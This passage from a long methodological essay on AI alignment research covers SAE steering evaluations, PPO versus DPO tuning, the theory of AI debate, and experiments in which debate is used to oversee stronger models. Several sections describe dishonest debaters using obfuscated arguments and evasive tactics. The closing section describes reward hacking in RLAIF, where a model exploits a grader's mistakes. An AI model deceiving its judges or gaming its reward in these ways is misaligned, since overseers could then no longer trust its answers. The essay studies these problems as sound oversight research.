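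$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

They then dropped features that scored below a threshold and repeated the AxBench test on the larger Gemma model.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs in the new test, no threshold | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Threshold 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Threshold 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
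| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But at layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared before they dropped any features. They suggest that this part may have come from drawing different instructions or from an unstable grading model. At layer 20, dropping features accounts for about 70% of the improvement. Dropping a feature also removes its concept from the evaluation, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. A fair comparison would require scoring LoRA and prompting on only the remaining concepts.

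Arad and colleagues didn't commit to one threshold before the test, but they reported results for all four, and the filtered SAEs beat the unfiltered ones at both layers with each threshold. In a separate experiment, dropping the same number of features at random didn't help. So the filter probably works on this model, though the choice of threshold somewhat inflates the best figures.

The benefit of filtering features by output score has not yet been reproduced elsewhere. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on the smaller Gemma model, following AxBench's procedure, and found no gain. Its own method of choosing features scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, so the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. Arad and colleagues, using a different measure, had found that the filter improved steering in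 the same model. Liu and colleagues note that their test also used a different grader, different instructions and a different rule for choosing steering strength, so they don't claim to have disproved the original result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels instead. They matched SAE features to the tags users had put on forum posts. They tuned this procedure on one layer and seven forums, then also tested it on another layer and four more forums. On several forums, SAEs came close to LoRA's AxBench score but stayed below prompting. The output score added little. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and they took LoRA's score from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also did better on the forum topics than on those concepts, so the forum topics may be easier. They also say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu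 and colleagues report otherwise.

### When the defender blames the test

Some defenders blame the setup of the test rather than the method. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned of an "interpretability illusion" in a common kind of experiment. Researchers pick a direction in a model's activations that might represent a concept, then copy the part of the activation along that direction from one run into another. If the output changes as expected, they conclude that the model stores the concept along that direction.

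A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(a,b)$. The number $a$ is 1 when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, but no later part of the model uses it. The number $b$ controls the output but is 0 on every real input. Copying along the diagonal direction from a run with the concept to one without it gives

$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

Now $b$ is 1 and the output changes, although the model never uses the concept. Copying $b$ alone would reveal the illusion, because $b$ was 0 in both runs and the output would stay the same.

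Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitively right explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They added that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions. The second point is about implementation, and people can test it by training directions better and trying them on new sentences. Retraining can't settle the first point, which is a disagreement about what should count as an explanation.

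Controls can also limit what counts as evidence of a good implementation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained models. Features that look meaningful are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found what a model learned. A repair that raises the interpretability score just as much on a random network has not made the SAE better at finding what the model learned.

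### Four conditions

These disputes suggest four conditions for accepting the defence:

1. The proponent names the fault. "The batches were too small" is a claim that others can check, while "it needed more tuning" is compatible with any result.
2. Other people can show the fault without using the disputed result, as the OPERA physicists could measure the delay in their cable. Basic PPO meets this condition because it made the model worse than no PPO.
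3. The proponent compares the repaired method with a baseline that has had the same tuning budget.
4. The repair works on data that nobody used to find it.

None of the defences of PPO or SAEs clearly meets all four conditions. Xu and colleagues' defence easily meets the first two, but they developed their repairs on benchmarks they also used for the final comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen's defence comes closest to meeting the fourth, with their extra layer and forums, but falls short on the third.

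The third condition matters because tuning can create a lead out of nothing. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, as plain DPO's did across Li's seeds. If one team reports a single run and the other reports the best of 20, the second will be ahead by

$$1.87\times2.27\approx4.2$$

points on average, where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about as large as ORPO's lead over plain DPO. The lead would vanish if both teams ran their chosen settings again with new seeds, which is one reason for the fourth condition.

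People can disagree about what counts as an equal budget. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, training with PPO takes four to eight times as much computation as training with its rivals, so the same number of tries gives PPO far more computing time. Labelled data are also part of the budget. SAEs learn without labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen needed a large collection of tagged posts to choose among the features. One solution is to plot each method's best score against the number of settings tried, as Lucic and colleagues did. Readers can then see whether one method is better at every budget or only overtakes the other after a long search.

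### The same excuse for the baseline

If poor tuning can excuse a method's failure, it can also excuse the baseline's. Xu and colleagues looked for faults when PPO made a model worse, so a DPO proponent may ask them to do the same for DPO. They did try to help DPO in several ways, such as by cleaning its data and training it in rounds, which makes their comparison fairer than many. Anyone who improves SAE steering by choosing better concepts should let the prompting baseline use those concepts too.

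The defence should face the same tests even when people change sides. Zhengxuan Wu and several others blamed the illusions on Makelov's experimental setup. They later wrote AxBench, which criticised SAEs, and proponents of SAEs blamed its setup.

Symmetry is harder to achieve when the test suits one side. Dotan and Milli (2020) observe in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that researchers committed to one type of model respond to failure by retuning it, or by blaming a shortage of data or computing power. They compare this to how scientists protect a hard core in Lakatos's account. Supporters of deep learning were right that it needed more data and computing power. But one method can be better with little data and another with a lot, so neither is better in all conditions. As deep learning rose, the field also began to judge methods more often in conditions that suited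 it. A defender who says "give it more data" should therefore report how the baseline performs with the extra data, and whether anyone who needs the method will have that much.

### When fragility counts against the method

Needing careful tuning is a drawback for any method. It becomes evidence against a safety method if users can't tell when they have tuned it badly. PPO's failures at programming were easy to notice because a program either passes its tests or fails them. But people who use a lie detector on a new model may have no confirmed lies to tune it on. If the detector works at only one layer in five and they can't tell which, they have a one-in-five chance of choosing a working layer, however accurate the detector is there.

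A defender who blames a method's failure on its settings should explain how a user would find the right ones without already having the answers the method is supposed to provide. An indirect signal may not be enough. For example, Mahadik found that DPO's validation loss, its error on preference pairs held out of training, poorly predicted which settings would do well on later benchmarks.

Researchers can also measure fragility directly by changing things a user might change. Xu and colleagues did this with a dataset about harmful requests and measured the percentage of safe answers.

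| Change | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a general model | 55.4 | 99.5 |
| Train the starting model on safe answers first | 71.8 | 99.6 |
| Also drop pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8 | 92.6 |
| Also drop pairs in which both answers are safe | 95.8 | 94.9 |

The last row shows that DPO can be about as safe as PPO with the right preparation. But DPO's score varies by 40 points across the four versions and PPO's by only 7, which matters if you can't be sure you prepared the data correctly. A comparison should also check whether the models answer questions, since PPO's model often declined to after the last change.

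A method's fragility counts against the claim that people can rely on it, but counts less against the idea behind it. For example, a lie detector that works at only one layer may still show that the model represents lying there. A proponent who claims both that the model represents lying and that people can rely on the detector should report the score at the best layer alongside the score a user would get without labelled lies to tune on.

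## Do agendas choose their next problems by plan or by patching?

In a programme with a positive heuristic, researchers choose their next problems in advance, as Newton did when he refined his models of the planets. Without such a plan, they wait for something to go wrong and then repair it, as Bohr's followers did by the mid-1920s. Each repair may work, but their next problem depends on what fails next.

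A rebuttal can look like a patch even when it was the next step in a plan written years earlier. We can check this in published papers by asking, for each step in a line of work, what problem prompted it, whether an earlier text had named that problem, and what new predictions the step made. Two lines of alignment research, the theory of AI debate and the methods that grew into SAEs, are long enough to examine this way.

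### The theory of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Its central claim was that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge alone can answer only questions that are quick to work out. If an AI supplies an answer with a proof, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. Each further turn of argument lets the judge settle harder questions. With enough turns between perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

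Suppose the question is how many primes are below $2^{100}$. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and after 100 rounds Alice's claim is about a single number, which the judge can check.

Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and finding out may be as hard as answering the original question. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. In their list of future work, they named this and the assumption that the judge never makes a mistake as simplifications, like Newton's fixed sun, for later theorists to remove. They also left open how to debate a process that involves chance, since Alice could choose the random events so that each looked plausible but the outcome was extremely improbable.

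The next problems came from debates between people. In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe how dishonest debaters dodged questions, used ambiguous words and later picked whichever meaning suited them, or kept steering the debate back to the same question. The team patched the rules to stop each trick.

One of these patches proved much more valuable than the others because, like Pauli's exclusion principle, it did far more than solve the problem that prompted it. To stop debaters from shifting their meaning, the team let each debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been said since. This rule, called cross-examination, also extends what perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which is probably a much larger class. Several later protocols rely on cross-examination.

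The team had no patch for what it called obfuscated arguments. Quick tests show that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest Alice can claim that it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor is. Alice can keep dividing the range, and her claim will be true of almost every piece the judge checks. An honest argument with many steps can look much the same to the judge, with one debater insisting there must be a mistake somewhere.

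Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that others had raised the general worry years before. They discovered that dishonest people could often build such arguments in ordinary language. They also wrote that a judge could still trust an argument short enough to search, or one robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed two of the simplifications from 2018. In the basic version of its protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

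For processes that involve chance, each debater supplies a random number and the protocol uses the fractional part of their sum, so neither can choose the outcome. The protocol also treats human judgement as partly random. If Alice says that three-quarters of people would find a flaw in a study and Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether close to three-quarters of them find one. The judge can rely on a small sample only if slight errors in such shares cannot change the final answer much.

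In return, Alice has to write out her whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own calculation is short. The 2023 paper closes by asking for a protocol that avoids this requirement and still gives the honest debater an efficient strategy.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) took up that question. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. He gives a probability for each, and Alice gains from a subclaim only if she can say in which direction his probability is wrong. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten, of which one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably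 true, so Bob is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she repeats this one level down, he is off by at most 0.01. Alice therefore can't benefit from a flaw she can't find herself.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, for some modest number $\rho$ and every $\epsilon>0$,

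$$P(\text{subclaim } i \text{ wrong})\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{conclusion wrong})\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

This is a precise version of the robustness that Barnes and Christiano described. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. An obvious example is a long mathematical proof in which any wrong step ruins the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say only that they mitigate the problem of obfuscated arguments.

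The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three coauthors found the mistake and corrected the definition. The correction resembles one of Lakatos's ad hoc changes in that it redefines a term to save a claim, but anyone can check whether the new proof works. The corrected definition is also equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists had already studied. The same three people, with Brown-Cohen, then used it to build a better protocol.

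Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain the protocol with an example about scientific papers. Alice claims that most papers on a topic support some conclusion, and specifically that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least one-sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two-thirds, and he has at least a

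$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$$

chance of picking one of these. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, one mistake could overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

The saving grows with the number of levels. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims and there are three levels of splitting, there are $99^3=970{,}299$ claims at the bottom. If every level is like the two-thirds example, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least $1/4^3=1/64$, so about 300 debates are enough to catch it 99% of the time.

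The 2025 protocol guaranteed honest answers only on average over many questions, a limitation that Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought was probably unavoidable. They were wrong, because the new protocol gives a guarantee for each question. They had also asked whether the method needed stability. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. This proof gave the theorists a reason to look beyond their own black-box approach.

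Two other papers from 2026 fit the plan less neatly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. Reading $\log_2 s+3$ bits is enough for a calculation of $s$ elementary operations, or about 23 bits for a million. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 about how much human time debate would take, but they suggested a different remedy. The 2026 result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not help with obfuscated arguments.

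Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theorists mostly ignored debate's role as a way of training AI systems. A winning honest strategy may exist without the debaters being able to learn it. They describe problems in which debaters who compete can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that a fallible judge can do disproportionate harm. For any constant $d>1$, there are problems on which the best learner makes $d$ mistakes if the judge is perfect, but $k$ wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of $dk$ mistakes.

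Irving and colleagues had named both problems, computing power and judges' mistakes, in 2018. For most of the next eight years the theorists concentrated on computing power, perhaps because it was easier to prove things about. So there was a plan, but it let them put off the problem of judges' mistakes, which may matter more in practice.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) gives a wider plan by outlining how a company could argue that an AI trained by debate is safe. The argument needs four claims: the AI has become good at debating, being good at debating makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Most of the theorems above bear on the second claim, and the work by Lechner and colleagues bears on the first, but the other two need different evidence.

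### From superposition to parameter decomposition

SAEs are also called a dictionary method because they learn a long list of directions from which to rebuild each activation. The method grew out of the idea of superposition. According to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Gabriel Goh wrote about superposition in 2016, and Chris Olah and colleagues used it in 2018 to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it in detail in small artificial networks in 2022.

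If superposition was the cause, the remedy was to look for directions that are rarely active. Neuroscientists had used sparse dictionaries for this since the 1990s, so the first SAEs for language models, in 2022 and 2023, followed from an existing idea. They also tested a new prediction, that the directions would be easier to interpret than single neurons. The directions were easier to interpret, although the later experiment on networks with random weights made this success less impressive.

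The early SAEs had a defect called shrinkage, which follows from their training formula. Take a single feature whose true strength is $a$. Training chooses the strength $z$ that minimises

$$(z-a)^2+\lambda z, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad z=a-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

as long as $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. If $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the SAE reports 0.8. The penalty is there to switch unneeded features off, but it also weakens the ones that stay on. Nobody needed an experiment to foresee this. Statisticians have used the same penalty since the 1990s under the name "lasso", in which one of the letters stands for "shrinkage".

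Three designs from 2024 address this problem. A gated SAE computes separately which features are active and how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the part that switches them on. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ strongest features for each input. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a feature's strength if it exceeds a learned threshold, sets it to zero otherwise, and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. All three reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, as their designers intended. This was good engineering, but it is little evidence about whether the features are concepts that the model uses. The designs were already available when the DeepMind team reported its negative result in March 2025.

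Transcoders, also from 2024, were meant to let researchers follow a calculation through part of a network in terms of features. An SAE rebuilds the activations it reads, while a transcoder reads that part's input and predicts its output. The goal of following calculations goes back to the circuits in *Zoom In*, so transcoders belong to the plan more clearly than the repairs for shrinkage do. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used a version of them to trace how a model reached particular answers, and checked some of the traces by altering the model's activations.

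The next defects were harder to repair because they came from sparsity itself. They included the splitting of features in larger SAEs and feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training rewards the SAE for using as few features as possible. The SAE can therefore build "starts with S" into the feature for "short" and leave the broad feature off. Someone using the broad feature to find words that start with S would then miss "short". TopK and JumpReLU do not prevent this, because they also keep the number of active features low.

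Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested dictionaries. Each group of features contains the smaller groups and has to rebuild the activations as well as it can without any features outside it. A broad feature in the smallest group therefore can't leave its exceptions to a narrow feature outside the group. These SAEs rebuild activations slightly less accurately.

Parameter decomposition gives up the assumption that caused the trouble. Sharkey takes splitting and absorption as signs that sparsity was the wrong target. The method writes a network's weights $W$ as a sum of components,

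$$W=\sum_i P_i$$

and looks for components that are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the output on inputs that don't use that fact. Anyone can always add more features to an SAE, and they may keep splitting. The components have to add up to the weights that the network already has, which leaves much less room for this.

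This single change of approach would address several problems at once and makes a prediction of its own, which counts against seeing it as a patch. It also wasn't only a reaction to the DeepMind result, since the review by Sharkey and colleagues had argued two months earlier that current decomposition methods "lack solid theoretical foundations". As of 2025, though, the new approach had resolved these problems only in theory.

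### A simple way to score the steps

A reader can score each step with three questions. Had someone named the problem before it caused a failure? Did the step predict something the earlier version did not? Has anyone confirmed the prediction? The answers for the steps above are roughly as follows.

| Step | Problem named beforehand? | New prediction | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination, 2020 | No | Debate can settle a larger class of problems | Proved |
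| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Yes, in 2018 | Honesty is affordable even against an unlimited opponent | Proved |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Yes, before 2020 | Flaws that nobody can find do not pay | Proved, after a correction |
| Reading few bits, 2026 | Partly, in 2018 | A judge can read very little of a debate | Proved |
| Sensitivity protocol, 2026 | Yes, in 2025 | Honesty wins on each question, up to a known limit | Proved |
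| Learning through debate, 2026 | Yes, in 2018 | Rivalry and wrong verdicts can prevent learning | Proved |
| First SAEs, 2022–23 | Yes, by 2018 | Directions are easier to interpret than neurons | Yes, with doubts |
| Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, 2024 | Foreseeable | Better reconstruction | Yes |
| Transcoders, 2024 | Yes, in 2020 | Calculations can be traced through a layer | In some cases |
| Matryoshka SAEs, 2025 | No | Less absorption | Yes |
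| Parameter decomposition, 2025 | Partly | Unused components can be removed harmlessly | Not yet in large models |

The theory of debate looks more like Newton's programme. Debate researchers repeatedly stated which of their assumptions were false, and later papers removed some of them. SAE designers more often learned what to fix when problems appeared. Nearly every step in both lines of work produced a new prediction, so neither is just a series of excuses. However, the predictions behind the SAE repairs were narrow.

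However, this comparison makes debate look better than it should. Theorists have to write down a theorem's assumptions, so they produce a list of future problems almost automatically. "Proved" also means only that a conclusion follows from those assumptions, which real judges and AI systems may not satisfy. SAE researchers worked with real models and found defects that nobody had listed. Among the debate steps, the only "no" was for the one that began with experiments on people. A programme could therefore do well in the table by avoiding experiments that might reveal unexpected problems.

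Fixing a defect that nobody foresaw is not a fault in itself. Cross-examination began as a repair and became a standard tool, and the mistake in the stability theorem led to a better protocol. Repairs are more worrying when each one leaves the plan no clearer about what to do next.

Hindsight is the scheme's most serious weakness. Irving and colleagues discuss ten reasons to worry about debate, from biased judges to AI systems that hack the software. With a list that long, almost any later problem will seem to have been predicted. One safeguard is to give full credit only when the earlier text specified what a solution would have to achieve, as the closing question of the 2023 paper did. A scorer should also count the listed worries that nobody pursued.

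The result also depends on which papers form the series. The table has one row for the rule changes of 2020, but Barnes and Christiano describe patching at least seven problems. With a row for each, debate would look much more like patching. Someone else might leave out parameter decomposition, arguing that it starts a new programme, or add abandoned SAE designs that few people remember. With five or six rows on each side, a couple of such choices can reverse the comparison. Two people should therefore agree on a rule for selecting papers before reading them, then score the steps separately.

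A forward-looking version would avoid most of the hindsight. Li and colleagues end by asking whether a protocol could get past their limit by exploiting Alice's own computing limits, or by not treating human judgement as a black box. Anyone can record those questions now, add the problem of fallible judges, and check in two years which ones new debate papers have addressed.

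## Did the defence of AI debate predict what later experiments found?

Theorists have proved what perfect debaters can achieve, but only experiments can show whether hearing real arguments brings a real judge closer to the truth. In 2022, two experiments found that debate did not help. Debate's proponents gave several explanations, and more than four years of later experiments now show how well those explanations predicted new results.

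In most of these experiments, one debater defends the right answer to a question, another defends a wrong one, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between the two answers. The researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how often the judge chooses it.

### Two negative results

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experienced writers read each story and argued for one of two answers, supporting it with up to three quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers. They had 90 seconds with the story, enough to skim or search it but not to read it.

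The workers saw the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. Quotations made them more accurate, but adding arguments brought no further gain. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that was tempting by both of the team's measures. On these, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions.

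Parrish and colleagues suggested in the same paper that this may have been because each writer had worked without seeing the other side's case. The strength of debate might lie in answering that case, so debate might need more than one turn.

They tested this within six months. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers added a counter-argument to each argument. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant. Careless writing probably doesn't explain the result, because team members who reread a sample rated the arguments above 7 out of 10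 on average, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the other side.

### Replies and their dates

In November 2023 a group at New York University that included some of the same people reported a positive result. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) listed three differences from the earlier experiments that might explain it. The new debates lasted as long as the judge wanted, the judge could question the debaters, and the judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The group also tried GPT-4 as a debater, found no benefit, and suggested that AI systems might not argue well enough yet.

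Of these replies, only the suggestion about extra turns was in print before anyone tested it. The suggestions about questioning and hidden text appeared in the same paper as the success they were meant to explain. Michael and colleagues settled their rules in pilots before collecting the main data, so they had acted on these ideas in advance, but an outsider can't tell how much they expected from each. They also changed all three things at once, so their result can't show which one mattered.

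The reply about weak debaters included a forecast. Michael and colleagues expected judges to become more accurate as debaters became more skilled. In what they called consultancy, the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and they expected judges to become less accurate as that expert became more skilled.

Judges in the 2022 experiments could click on a quotation to see it in the story, so unverifiable quotations can't explain those failures. Checking quotations became important only when researchers began to hide the story from judges.

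### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hired members of a university debating team and gave them the stories. A tool marked which quotations were real. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a just significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the debaters changed over time, so these differences may account for part of the gap between debate and consultancy with people.

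The scoring rule shows whether the judges' time was well spent. If a judge finally gave the right answer a probability of $p$ and had asked for $t$ further rounds, the score was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

A judge who immediately answered "50–50" and stopped would score $-1$. Judges averaged $-0.89$ in human debates and from $-1.16$ to $-1.24$ in the other three conditions, so by this measure only human debate did better than an immediate "50–50".

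Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question, again hiding the story from judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge chose the most persuasive one.

| Judge | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
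| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The team also ranked 20 debaters with Elo ratings, which chess players use. A debater rated $d$ points above its opponent should win a share of debates equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

or 64% for a lead of 100 points. Debaters with higher ratings gained more from being given the right answer to defend, and when two copies of a highly rated debater argued with each other, the judge was more accurate. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

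This is the defence's most impressive success. A critic could reasonably have expected more persuasive AI systems to fool judges more often, as the more persuasive consultants did. The forecast was also published first. However, the two projects shared a senior researcher, Samuel Bowman, and Khan and colleagues had probably started work before the forecast appeared, since their human trials alone took about nine weeks.

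Some of the honest side's advantage may come from the AI systems being bad at lying. Khan and colleagues point out that developers had trained these models to be honest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on questions with no agreed answer, models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. The honest side's advantage could shrink with a model that had learned to deceive.

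The other replies did worse. People who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as people who read a finished transcript. AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones became less accurate after that. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. That fits what Parrish and colleagues saw in 2022, so on reading tasks, debaters may help mainly by finding the right passages.

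*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included a control called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side responds to the other.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounts for nearly all of the gain on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones. Judges were equally accurate in debates of one turn and of two. By the end of 2024, the evidence suggested that Parrish and colleagues had blamed the wrong thing, since debate worked on these stories once the judge could not see them, whether or not the debaters had many turns.

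### When the judge can see everything

A judge who can't see a story will do better with quotations from it than without, as most critics of debate would have predicted. Supervising a very capable AI is a harder problem, because the judge may have all the information and still be unable to work out the answer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated and four models judged. Debate was better than consultancy on every task, but they conceded that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

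It was much harder for debate to outperform a judge answering alone. When judges couldn't see the story, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though they all did better when they could read the text. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy less than Khan and colleagues had found, and had little effect on the text questions with nothing hidden.

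The defence then became narrower. Kenton and colleagues set aside Gemini Pro 1.5 because it was as strong as the debaters, and Gemma 7B because it was probably too weak to follow them. Excluding Gemini Pro 1.5 is fair, since debate was always meant for judges weaker than the debaters. Excluding Gemma 7B looks like accommodation, because they offered the explanation with the result and didn't specify a minimum ability for a judge.

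Later work gave some support to the idea that debate needs a judge of some minimum ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested code, logic and mathematics with much newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge. They found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. But this helps a user only if they can tell whether a judge is above that level without first testing whether debate works.

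A judge's accuracy on the questions doesn't seem to be enough to predict whether debate will help it. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges were both about 85% accurate before the debates. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite significant. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests a better check, which is whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones more reliably than the judge can, and whether the judge verifies the critic's points or just trusts them. Researchers can compare the critic's reliability with the judge's before running any debates, which gives the narrower claim some testable content of its own.

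Human judges have benefited from debate more consistently. Carro and colleagues asked non-experts about ten little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half of the participants to start from a false general belief. Nothing was hidden from the judges. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while consultancy made no significant difference. Even 57.6% is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% on those questions was far from significant.

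*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported a similar result for claims about COVID-19. The participants held mainstream or sceptical views, and debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had named strong prior opinions as a case they had not tested, so these two experiments support the defence in a new case where it could have failed.

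### Training the debaters

Kenton and colleagues also replied to their mixed 2024 results by pointing out that nearly all the experiments had asked existing models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning. They hoped that such training would improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task. But they admitted it was a mildly bad sign for such training that neither extra turns nor choosing the best of several arguments had helped.

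Some of the same researchers ran the experiment two years later. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), another AI model grades the answers, and the grades serve as rewards. The method's main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

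In the debate version, the model solved a problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker model judged eight times whether Alice was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, a clear sign of reward hacking. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed

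$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 45\%$$

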